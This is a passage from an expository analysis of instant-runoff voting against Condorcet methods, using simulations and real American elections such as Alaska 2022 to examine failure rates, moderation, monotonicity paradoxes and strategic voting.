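The table gives each model's rate of Condorcet failure for a very large electorate. Only the last column is comparable with Graham-Squire and McCune's 1.1 percent, because both leave out the same kinds of elections.

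| Model | All elections | Elections with a Condorcet winner and no first-preference majority |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| Evenly spread voters, random candidates | 19.4% | 38.9% |

At these rates, 181 elections would contain about seven, 14 and 70 failures. The actual number was two.

Spatial models that place voters in clusters also give high rates of Condorcet failure when the electorate is polarized. McCune and Wilson don't report these rates, but they simulate how often IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score. With complete rankings, a Condorcet winner never has the lowest score, so when voters and candidates are placed on a line, every such result is a Condorcet failure. This happened in 1.7 percent of simulated elections when voters formed one cluster around the centre, and in 8.9 percent when they formed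 two equal clusters well apart, so the failure rates in these models must be at least that high.

### Why elections and models disagree

Under the impartial culture model, all candidates are equally popular except for chance variation. With many voters, the three candidates finish almost level, and small chance differences decide both the order of elimination and the pairwise contests. McCune and Wilson describe the model as a worst case for this reason. In real elections, some candidates are better known or better liked, and the same candidate tends to do well both on first preferences and head to head.

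The line model has the opposite problem, because it gives voters a realistic structure but places candidates anywhere on the line. Two of the three often land close enough to the centre to squeeze the third candidate's first-choice vote. The model has no parties to choose between those two before the election, and no voters who back a candidate for reasons other than position.

Modeling an election on a line, or at least on a map, is probably reasonable. Darlington cites a study of hundreds of real elections by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, which found that spatial models fit the ballots far better than models in which candidates differ only in general excellence. The assumption that candidates are placed at random seems weaker.

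Some failures also go undetected because voters don't rank every candidate. In Alaska's August 2022 election, roughly 34,000 Palin voters ranked Begich second. If 8,409 of them had ranked only Palin, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner on the ballots and the election would not have counted as a failure, even though those voters' opinions of Begich would have been the same. The observed rate is based on ballots as cast, so the rate based on voters' full opinions could be higher.

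### How IRV keeps out extreme candidates

When IRV misses the Condorcet winner on a line, it elects someone farther from the median voter. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, prove a limit on how far. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner does too. They call this interval an exclusion zone because a single candidate inside it is enough to keep everyone outside from winning.

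The proof uses the one-third threshold. Consider the moment when only one candidate, X, is left inside the zone:

- If rivals remain on both sides, they are more than two-thirds apart. X has half of that distance, which is more than a third of the vote.
- X therefore reaches the last two and wins, because X is closer to the centre than anyone outside the zone.
- If rivals remain on one side only, X already has a majority.

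The zone cannot be narrower. With candidates at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.81, the middle one has 30.5 percent of first preferences and is eliminated, and the candidate at 0.20 wins the final round with 50.5 percent. IRV can thus elect a candidate with only a fifth of the electorate to their left instead of the median voter's favourite.

Plurality offers no such protection. Tomlinson and colleagues show that any candidate not at the very end of the line can be made to win by adding enough other candidates to split the rest of the vote. In their example of the usual pattern, four candidates stand at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.85. The candidate at 0.85 wins under plurality with 37.5 percent because the other three divide the left and centre. Under IRV, the votes for the two leftmost candidates eventually transfer to the candidate at 0.40, who wins.

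A Condorcet method has the strongest effect of the three. It always elects the candidate closest to the median voter, so every interval centred on 0.5, however narrow, is an exclusion zone.

The theorem assumes that voters are spread evenly from left to right, but it also holds for uneven electorates if voters judge how far away a candidate is by how many other voters stand in between. Each voter's position is then their rank from left to right, and ranks are evenly spread by definition. If voters judge by actual distance instead, polarization matters. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that IRV still has an exclusion zone when somewhat more of the voters are near the ends, but only up to a point. In a strongly polarized version of their four-candidate example, IRV elects the candidate at 0.20.

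### The simulated states of Atkinson, Foley and Ganz

American electorates may be polarized enough for this to matter. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. Foley writes on Election Law Blog that the aim was to compare Alaska's system, in which four candidates reach an IRV general election, with the same system using a Condorcet method.

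The study placed each state's voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how strongly they identified with a party. Strong Democrats went into the leftmost fifth, strong Republicans into the rightmost fifth, and people who leaned to neither party into the middle. In most states this produced two large groups near the ends. The study ran 100,000 simulated elections for each state, each with four candidates picked at random from the voters. Every voter ranked all four candidates from nearest to farthest.

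The Condorcet winners clustered tightly around the median voter, while the IRV winners were much more spread out, especially in evenly divided, polarized states. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that reformers worried about polarization should prefer a Condorcet method.

The two winners differ because of the centre squeeze. The conclusion therefore depends on voters ranking a second choice, which all voters in these simulations do.

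### Adding partial ballots, abstention and uncertainty

*Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the simulations with less perfect voters. It used the same survey but placed people by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, which gave three clusters in most states, including one in the middle. It also tested a more polarized version, closer to the original study, by moving people in the middle towards the party they leaned to.

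They then changed the voters' behaviour in three ways:

- Voters leave distant candidates off their ballots. With four candidates, a voter ranks only those within 0.26 of their own position. McCune and colleagues chose the cutoff so that about a third of voters rank a single candidate, as in real American elections.
- Voters stay at home if no candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- Voters misjudge each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

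The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line one unit long, in four-candidate elections with the polarized electorates. "Ideal" means that everyone votes, ranks all four candidates and knows where they stand, and "realistic" means that all three changes apply. The gap is how much farther the IRV winner is from the median voter than the Condorcet winner is.

| | IRV, ideal | Condorcet, ideal | Gap | IRV, realistic | Condorcet, realistic | Gap |
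|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0.132 | 0.097 | 36% | 0.163 | 0.132 | 23% |
| Michigan | 0.189 | 0.134 | 41% | 0.258 | 0.239 | 8% |
| Vermont | 0.067 | 0.059 | 14% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0% |
| All states | 0.142 | 0.101 | 41% | 0.183 | 0.173 | 6% |

These results agree with the original study in the ideal case. With realistic voters, most of the gap disappears on average, though more of it remains in Alaska than in most states.

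The gap between IRV and Condorcet winners narrows with realistic voters because Condorcet winners move away from the median voter more than IRV winners do. The distance rises from 0.101 with ideal voters to 0.173 with realistic ones for Condorcet winners, and from 0.142 to 0.183 for IRV winners. Plurality winners are farthest in both cases, at 0.197 and 0.203. By this measure, IRV delivers a little over half of a Condorcet method's improvement on plurality with ideal voters and about two-thirds with realistic ones, but the Condorcet improvement is much smaller with realistic voters.

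Nearly all of the change comes from the partial ballots. The averages for all states, with one change at a time, are:

| Change to the ideal case | IRV | Condorcet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.101 | 41% |
| Voters omit distant candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 3% |
| Voters shorten ballots at random | 0.152 | 0.129 | 18% |
| Distant voters abstain | 0.182 | 0.140 | 30% |
| Voters misjudge positions | 0.141 | 0.101 | 40% |

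So the result depends heavily on why voters stop ranking. For example, under the distance rule, a voter at −0.40 choosing among candidates at −0.35, 0 and 0.40 ranks only the first. The voter is much closer to the centrist than to the candidate on the right, but the ballot doesn't record that preference, so the centrist loses a vote in that pairwise contest. When many voters on both sides do this, the centrist stops being the Condorcet winner. If voters shorten their ballots at random instead, more of these preferences are recorded, and nearly half of the gap remains.

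McCune and colleagues acknowledge that the distance rule may be wrong, because a voter on the far left may dislike the candidate on the far right enough to rank everyone else. Alaska's August 2022 ballots give this doubt some support. About 63 percent of Peltola's supporters and 58 percent of Palin's ranked Begich second, giving the candidate in the middle the majority of second preferences that the centre squeeze requires.

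Moving from the ideal case to realistic voters generally removes most of the gap between the two winners when there are four candidates, but not always when there are three. In three-candidate elections with Michigan's polarized electorate, the IRV winner is 16 percent farther from the median voter than the Condorcet winner in the ideal case (0.184 against 0.158) and 19 percent farther with realistic voters (0.258 against 0.217). In California, the same change cuts the gap from 15 percent to about 3 percent.

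Average distance is also a poor guide to how often the methods agree. In the three-cluster version of Michigan, with four candidates and realistic voters, IRV winners were on average slightly closer to the median voter than Condorcet winners (0.116 versus 0.122). Yet the two methods chose different people in about 35 percent of the elections. IRV chose candidates in the middle or somewhat liberal more often than the Condorcet method did, and somewhat conservative candidates less often.

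Someone who cares only about moderation might prefer another method. In the realistic elections with polarized electorates and four candidates, Bucklin voting had the lowest average distance in 29 states, the Borda count in 21, and a Condorcet method in none. Bucklin voting adds second preferences to first ones, then third, until a candidate has a majority. Methods that give direct credit for second places help a centrist whom many voters rank second, even when some of those voters rank nobody below the centrist.

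### Who would stand under another rule

All these comparisons hold the candidates fixed. Researchers recount the same ballots by another method, or simulate both methods with the same four citizens as candidates. But candidates consider the voting method when deciding whether to run and what to stand for, and ballots from an IRV election cannot show what they would have decided under a different one.

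The example at the start of this section shows how much this could matter. The candidate at 0.50 loses under IRV to rivals at 0.30 and 0.72, and moving anywhere between them doesn't help. But suppose this candidate moves to 0.29, just to the left of the left-hand rival:

| | Mover (0.29) | Left (0.30) | Right (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | 29.5% | 21.5% | 49% |
| Final round under IRV | 50.5% | out | 49.5% |

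The candidate who moves to 0.29 squeezes out the rival at 0.30 and wins. Under a Condorcet method the same move would be a mistake, because the candidate would win at 0.50 and lose at 0.29. Politicians would therefore have reason to take different positions under the two rules, and voters would fill in different ballots.

A centrist who expects a squeeze may also decide not to run. If only the candidates at 0.30 and 0.72 stand, the left one wins under every method, and the election counts as a success for IRV. The failure rate on real ballots counts a squeeze only when the squeezed candidate ran, so a low rate doesn't show that IRV seldom deprives voters of the candidate they would have preferred. The number of such candidates who stay out is unknown.

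Atkinson and Ganz argue in *Robust Electoral Competition* that a Condorcet method would make the most difference here. They expect it to produce more representative winners because every candidate would have to worry about a challenger closer to what most voters want. If they are right, a recount of existing ballots understates the benefit, because it leaves out the new candidates the rule would attract and the positions existing candidates would have to change.

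McCune and colleagues see risks in the same pressure. If all the candidates move to the centre, voters may be unable to tell them apart and may rank only one. A third or fourth candidate might see no point in entering. Voters may also object to a winner with the fewest first preferences. But voters who knew that their second choices would always count might rank more candidates, which would make the ideal simulations the more realistic ones. McCune and colleagues think this is possible but doubt it, because many voters under IRV leave candidates out despite having little reason to.

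How candidates choose their platforms also complicates the case for IRV over plurality. Tomlinson and colleagues deliberately leave strategic positioning out of their theorem. *Politics Transformed?* describes a model that includes it, in which candidates can either mobilize their core supporters or appeal to undecided voters. In that model, ranked-choice voting makes platforms more polarized than plurality does when voters are not very engaged, party loyalties are strong and one side has more core supporters than the other. IRV could therefore be better at choosing a moderate from a given field and still leave voters with a more extreme field.

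## What the order of elimination does to voters' incentives

In Alaska's special election of August 2022, IRV eliminated Nick Begich because he had 5,163 fewer votes than Sarah Palin, and Mary Peltola then beat Palin. If Palin had been eliminated instead, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. A few thousand different ballots could therefore have changed who came last and so who won, and some of the ways voters could have caused this seem perverse.

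The table starts with three candidates remaining. Each of the last three columns shows the count if 6,000 people who voted for Palin had behaved differently.

| | Actual count | Switch to Peltola | Stay at home | Put Begich first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 | 59,810 |
| Eliminated | Begich | Palin | Palin | Palin |
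| Final round | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |

### Gaining votes and losing the election

In the "Switch to Peltola" column, 6,000 of the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin instead rank Peltola first and Palin second. Peltola loses the election despite gaining these 6,000 votes.

A voting rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, and changing nothing else, never makes the winner lose. IRV is not monotonic, because in some elections this change would make the winner lose. Such an election is called a monotonicity failure.

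Begich wins if between 5,164 and 8,407 voters switch from Palin to Peltola. If x voters switch, Palin falls below Begich when 58,973 − x < 53,810, and Begich still beats Peltola in the final round when 87,859 > 79,451 + x. The slightly different ballot totals in Graham-Squire and McCune give a range of 5,165 to 8,429. Peltola still beats Palin if fewer voters switch, and she beats Begich if more do.

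It also matters whose votes Peltola gains. If the switchers had ranked Palin first and Begich second, each switch would have taken a vote from Begich in the final round and given one to Peltola. Begich's lead of 8,408 would have been gone after 4,204 switches, before Palin dropped to last place, so Peltola could have won over any number of those voters without losing the election. She could also have won over Begich's own supporters without that risk, because Begich would only have fallen further behind.

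### Staying at home

In the "Stay at home" column, 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third do not vote. Begich then beats Peltola, so these voters would have got a better result by abstaining. Theorists call this a no-show paradox. According to *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, this was the first documented case in an American ranked-choice election.

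The range is the same as before. Each absent voter reduces Palin's total by one vote. In the final round, each absent voter also reduces Begich's total by one, whereas each switcher added one to Peltola's, and either change shifts the margin between Begich and Peltola by one vote.

Ranking Begich first and Palin second, as in the last column, would have served these voters much better than staying at home. This is called compromise voting, which means putting a less preferred but stronger candidate first to keep out someone worse. Each such ballot moves one vote from Palin to Begich, so the gap of 5,163 closes twice as fast and 2,582 voters are enough. Begich would still have won if all 34,049 people who voted Palin > Begich had done this, because their ballots already counted for him against Peltola.

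Later-no-harm meant that Palin's supporters could not hurt her by ranking Begich second, but they could still hurt Begich by ranking Palin first, and they did. Voters under plurality also risk electing the candidate they like least by voting for their favourite. IRV removes that risk when the favourite is too weak to survive the early rounds, but not when the favourite is strong enough to eliminate the compromise candidate and too weak to win the final round.

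### Losing votes and winning in San Francisco

Monotonicity can also fail in the other direction, when a losing candidate would have won with less support. Graham-Squire and McCune found a case in the 2020 election for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Joel Engardio led when three candidates remained but lost the final round to Myrna Melgar by 18,561 to 16,370.

Suppose 800 voters who ranked Engardio first and Vilaska Nguyen second had reversed the two:

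| | Actual count | After 800 reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Engardio | 14,119 | 13,319 |
| Melgar | 11,652 | 11,652 |
| Nguyen | 10,855 | 11,655 |
| Final round | Melgar 18,561, Engardio 16,370 | Engardio 17,369, Nguyen 17,363 |

Melgar is eliminated three votes behind Nguyen, and Engardio then beats Nguyen by six. Nguyen is an easier opponent for Engardio than Melgar, so Engardio's supporters would have gained if some of them had ranked Nguyen first.

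The tactic would have worked only with 798 to 802 reversals. With 797, Nguyen would still have been last. With 803, Nguyen would have tied with Engardio in the final round, and with more, Nguyen would have won.

In the 2021 election in Minneapolis's Ward 2, which had a Condorcet cycle, the winner could have lost by gaining first-choice votes, and a losing candidate could have won by giving some up. If between 437 and 756 voters who ranked Yusra Arab first and the winner, Robin Wonsley Worlobah, second had put Worlobah first, Arab would have been eliminated before Cam Gordon, who would then have beaten Worlobah. If between 80 and 112 voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had reversed them, Worlobah would have been eliminated and Arab would have won.

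### Pierce County's limited compromise

In the Alaska example, there is no upper limit on how many people can vote for a compromise candidate, but in other elections too many people can do it. In Pierce County's 2008 race for county executive, McCarthy beat Bunney in the final round after Goings was eliminated. When three candidates remained, Bunney had 118,690 supporters, of whom 27,661 had ranked Goings second and McCarthy last. They could have elected Goings if enough of them had ranked Goings first.

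Goings had 77,427 votes and McCarthy 92,208, so at least 14,782 voters had to move from Bunney to Goings for Goings to pass McCarthy. (Graham-Squire and McCune say 14,792, but their text gives Goings ten votes fewer than their table does.) McCarthy would then have been eliminated, and transfers from those ballots would have elected Goings. But no more than 26,481 voters could move, because Bunney also had to stay ahead of McCarthy. If all 27,661 had moved, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would have beaten Goings by 119,583 to 105,088.

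The strategy therefore works if between 53 and 96 percent of these voters follow it, but fails if nearly all of them do. They would also have needed to know that Bunney would lose the final round, and the margin was only 4,054 votes.

Compromise voting in Alaska would have elected the Condorcet winner, Begich, but in Pierce County it would have eliminated the Condorcet winner, McCarthy. A candidate who loses to McCarthy head to head could then have won.

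### More than a quarter each

Morton proves that, with three candidates and full rankings, extra support can make the winner lose only if all three have more than a quarter of first preferences. Call the winner A, the runner-up B and the eliminated candidate C. The extra support has to come from B's voters and push B below C. A must still have less than half, or A would win at once. B and C then share more than half, and C has more than B, so C has more than a quarter. C was originally last, so A and B also started with more than a quarter. The argument doesn't use second preferences, so it applies to partial ballots as well.

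Extra support can make an IRV winner lose only to a candidate who beats that winner head to head, so it can never defeat an IRV winner who is the Condorcet winner. The three known American cases fit this rule. In Burlington and Alaska the Condorcet winner lost, and in Minneapolis there was no Condorcet winner because the head-to-head results formed a cycle.

Morton shows that the reverse failure requires the winner to have between a quarter and a third of first preferences and the runner-up to have more than a third. When three candidates were left in San Francisco, Melgar had 31.8 percent and Engardio had 38.5 percent.

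Morton defends IRV by linking both its monotonicity failures and its failures to elect a Condorcet winner to cycles. When monotonicity fails in a three-candidate race with full rankings, either there is a cycle or the Condorcet winner has less than a third of first preferences. Morton adds that whenever IRV misses a Condorcet winner, one could create a cycle by changing only preferences that are never counted. Morton takes this to mean that the voters had nearly reached an impasse, which no rule could resolve to everyone's satisfaction.

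Unlike the Minneapolis election, which did produce a cycle, Alaska's was some way from one. For a cycle to occur, 18,800 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second, about two in five, would have had to rank Palin second instead. Only 4,645 of Peltola's supporters actually ranked Palin second.

### How often it happens

Graham-Squire and McCune searched their 182 elections for all of these failures. They also looked for truncation failures, in which a group of voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or, in the extreme case of a no-show paradox, by not voting.

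| Failure | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winner would lose with more support | Burlington 2009, Minneapolis Ward 2 2021, Alaska August 2022 | 1.6% |
| Loser would win with less support | San Francisco District 7 2020, Minneapolis Ward 2 2021 | 1.1% |
| Truncation, including no-show | Alaska August 2022 | 0.5% |
| Compromise voting would have paid | The three in the top row, Pierce County 2008, Oakland mayor 2010, Berkeley District 2 2016, Minneapolis Ward 3 2017 | 3.8% |

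The table has only eight elections, and the rates would be even lower if the collection included races won on first preferences. However, the search program may miss some failures, even though it tries many changes to the ballots.

In Morton's model of three-candidate elections, about 2.1 percent are open to the first kind of failure and 1.05 percent to the second. Three-quarters of the model's elections have a first-preference majority, and among the rest the rates are about 8 and 4 percent, several times higher than in the American data. Morton expected this difference, because real elections seldom have three candidates of similar strength.

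In four of the seven elections where compromise voting would have helped the voters who used it, IRV had elected the Condorcet winner, so the strategy could work only by getting that candidate eliminated. Voters had the most reason to regret an honest ballot in the other three, Alaska, Burlington and Minneapolis Ward 2, because the strategy would have worked there even if everyone who preferred the compromise candidate to the winner had used it.

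### Whether voters could use this

Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that anyone could exploit the monotonicity and no-show failures, and the numbers of voters required support that doubt. Nobody can organize between 798 and 802 people to desert Engardio. In Alaska, voters who understood the count well enough to stay home on purpose would not have done so, since ranking Begich first needed half as many people and would still have worked if more joined in.

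They think Alaska in August 2022 was the one election in which voters might have worked out that they should compromise. The race had only three candidates, and Palin was nationally known and polarizing. A Republican who ranked Palin first could probably have guessed that Peltola would beat her in the final round.

The November rerun tested whether such voters would learn from Palin's loss in August. Palin again finished ahead of Begich. With three candidates left, her share of the two Republicans' combined vote fell only from 52.3 percent in August to 51.8 percent in November. If many of her supporters had decided to compromise, that share should have dropped sharply.

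This is good evidence that few Palin voters switched to Begich for strategic reasons, though the electorate was 40 percent larger, so some switching could be hidden among the new voters. It is weaker evidence about whether switching would have helped them. By November Peltola beat both Republicans head to head, so moving votes from Palin to Begich could no longer have changed the winner.

Computer scientists have shown that IRV is also computationally hard to manipulate. Deciding whether a group of voters could change the result is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. This offers little protection in Alaska, where a general election has four main candidates and only 24 possible orders of eliminating them.

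In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) suggest reading measures of manipulability as measures of regret. On this reading, the measures show how often a group would discover after an honest vote that it could have had a better result, whether or not anyone could have planned it. More than 34,000 Palin supporters were in that position in August 2022.

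### Abstaining under a Condorcet rule

Some Condorcet rules avoid monotonicity failures. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Moving the winner up on a ballot can only improve the winner's pairwise results, and it leaves contests between the other candidates unchanged, so the winner still wins.

The rule that checks for a Condorcet winner before each elimination does less well. It would have elected Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington. A Condorcet winner who gains support remains one, so under this rule extra support can make a winner lose only when there is a cycle, which is rare. This happens in Minneapolis, where the rule elects Worlobah through an IRV elimination, and the same 437 to 756 extra first preferences would still make Worlobah lose.

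Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is subject to the no-show paradox, in which someone would do better by not voting. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) lowered the number of voters to 12, using a program that tests logical formulas. The program also constructed a Condorcet rule that avoids the paradox for four candidates and up to 11 voters, so the number cannot be lowered further.

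An example with minimax shows how it happens:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | B > D > C > A |
| 20 | C > A > B > D |
| 10 | A > B > D > C |
| 10 | D > C > A > B |
| 10 | A > B > C > D |

The ten voters in the bottom row prefer B to C. The next table gives each candidate's worst pairwise defeat with and without them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ten | 45 | **15** | 25 | 45 |
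| With the ten | 35 | 25 | **15** | 55 |

If the ten voters stay at home, B wins, but if they vote, C wins, even though they prefer B to C. Their sincere ranking of A above B widens B's loss to A, and their sincere ranking of C above D narrows C's loss to D.

The theorem does not apply to races with three candidates. Moulin showed that in such races, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order avoids the no-show paradox. Under a minimax count of Alaska's three-way race, Palin's supporters would not have got a worse result by turning out than by staying home.

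The paradox should also be rare under any Condorcet rule. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner if a group of voters stays home, and Y is the Condorcet winner if they vote. If the group's members prefer X to Y, X still beats Y when they vote, so Y cannot be the Condorcet winner. The paradox can therefore occur only if at least one of the two cases, with the group or without it, has no Condorcet winner. American elections almost always have one. Moulin's theorem is a good reply to anyone who rejects IRV simply because the no-show paradox is possible, but it doesn't show that the paradox is equally common under both kinds of rule.

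### Burying a rival

The more serious worry about Condorcet rules is burying, or insincerely ranking a strong rival low. Nanson conceded that burying cannot help a voter's favourite under IRV, but it can under a Condorcet rule because every ranking counts from the start.

In the 100-ballot election, C is the Condorcet winner. The 35 voters who support B honestly rank C second and A last. If enough of them put A second and C last, A beats C head to head. C still beats B and B still beats A, so there is now a cycle, and the result depends on the rule for resolving it:

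| B's supporters who bury C | Minimax | Repeated Condorcet check | Bottom-two contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | C | C | C |
| 11 to 19 | C | B | A |
| 21 or more | A | B | A |

Under the repeated check, B's supporters can elect B by burying C. This leaves no Condorcet winner, so C is eliminated for having the fewest first preferences, and B then beats A. Under the other two rules, burying C never elects B and can elect A, whom B's supporters like least. If A's 40 supporters try to bury C, the result is bad for them under all three rules because B becomes the Condorcet winner.

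Alaska's August ballots follow the same pattern. If 18,800 of Peltola's supporters had moved Begich from second place to last, below Palin, the repeated check would have elected Peltola. Under minimax by margins, Begich would still have won until 21,420 of them did this, and then Palin would have won. Under minimax by votes against, Peltola would have won once 24,242 of them did this.

Defenders of IRV are right that Peltola's supporters would have been tempted to vote insincerely under some Condorcet rules but were not under IRV. But Palin's supporters were tempted to compromise under IRV. Similarly, IRV elects B in the 100-ballot election, but eight of A's supporters could have elected C by ranking C first.

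### Which rules resist strategy best

Researchers compare voting rules by counting the elections in which some group of voters, who all prefer another candidate to the one who wins when everyone votes honestly, could elect that candidate by changing their ballots. The group can be any size, its members know how everyone else is voting, and no other voters change their ballots in response.

In simulations, IRV is among the rules most resistant to strategic voting. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), Green-Armytage compared eight rules using three ways of generating elections and found that IRV was the least vulnerable overall. Plurality was the most vulnerable to compromise voting. In *Statistical evaluation of voting rules* (2016), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman extended the comparison to 54 rules and six ways of generating elections. IRV and Condorcet–Hare, which elects the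 Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner otherwise, resisted strategy better than any other non-dictatorial rule.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains why IRV often resists coalitional manipulation using the idea of a super Condorcet winner. This is a candidate who has more than an equal share of first preferences in every set of candidates that includes them: more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. IRV elects such a candidate, and no group that prefers someone else can prevent it by changing their votes. Suppose a group wants D to beat the super Condorcet winner, S. S must then come last in some round while D is still in the race. Everyone in the group prefers D to S, so none of the votes S would get in that round from sincere ballots come from the group, and the group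 can't take any away. S therefore still has more than an equal share and can't be last.

The one-third threshold also applies to strategic voting. Melgar and McCarthy each had just under a third of the vote with three candidates left, and groups of voters could have unseated both.

Durand tested the idea on 162 political elections from FairVote's collection, varying the ballots slightly to produce 10,044 examples. A super Condorcet winner existed in 96.2 percent of them, and IRV was safe from manipulation by any group in 96.3 percent. But many voters had left candidates unranked, and Durand filled in the missing rankings at random, so the figures describe somewhat more complete ballots than people cast.

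*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) covers most of the other standard rules. In its model, each voter adopts one particular ranking with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Every rule has a threshold probability above which a large electorate is almost certainly safe from strategic groups and below which it is almost certainly vulnerable.

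| Rule | Threshold, three candidates | Threshold, five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs, bottom-two contest | 14% | 14% |
| Borda elimination | 14% | 20% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% |

The methods ranked in nearly the same order in the model as on FairVote's ballots and on a larger set built from film ratings. By this measure, neither minimax nor Maskin and Foley's Total Vote Runoff, which is Borda elimination, does better than plurality with three candidates. With five, Total Vote Runoff does only slightly better than plurality.

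But these results are compatible with a rule that both resists strategy and elects the Condorcet winner. Durand's 2025 proof also covers Condorcet–Hare and four related hybrids, including Benham's rule, which is the repeated Condorcet check. Green-Armytage, in *Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods*, had already recommended four such hybrids for serious consideration. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that, for most rules, adding a provision to elect the Condorcet winner cannot make an election newly open to strategy. Alaska is consistent with this. Peltola's supporters could have buried Begich under the hybrid, but Palin's supporters could already have changed the result under IRV.

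The counts don't measure how much a voter must give up to use each strategy. To compromise, Palin's supporters had to stop ranking her first, and few did so even after she lost. Peltola's supporters could have buried Begich by swapping two names lower on the ballot, while still ranking Peltola first. More people might therefore vote strategically under a hybrid than under IRV, even if the hybrid is vulnerable in no more elections. This can't yet be tested in public elections, because no American government fills a single office with such a rule.
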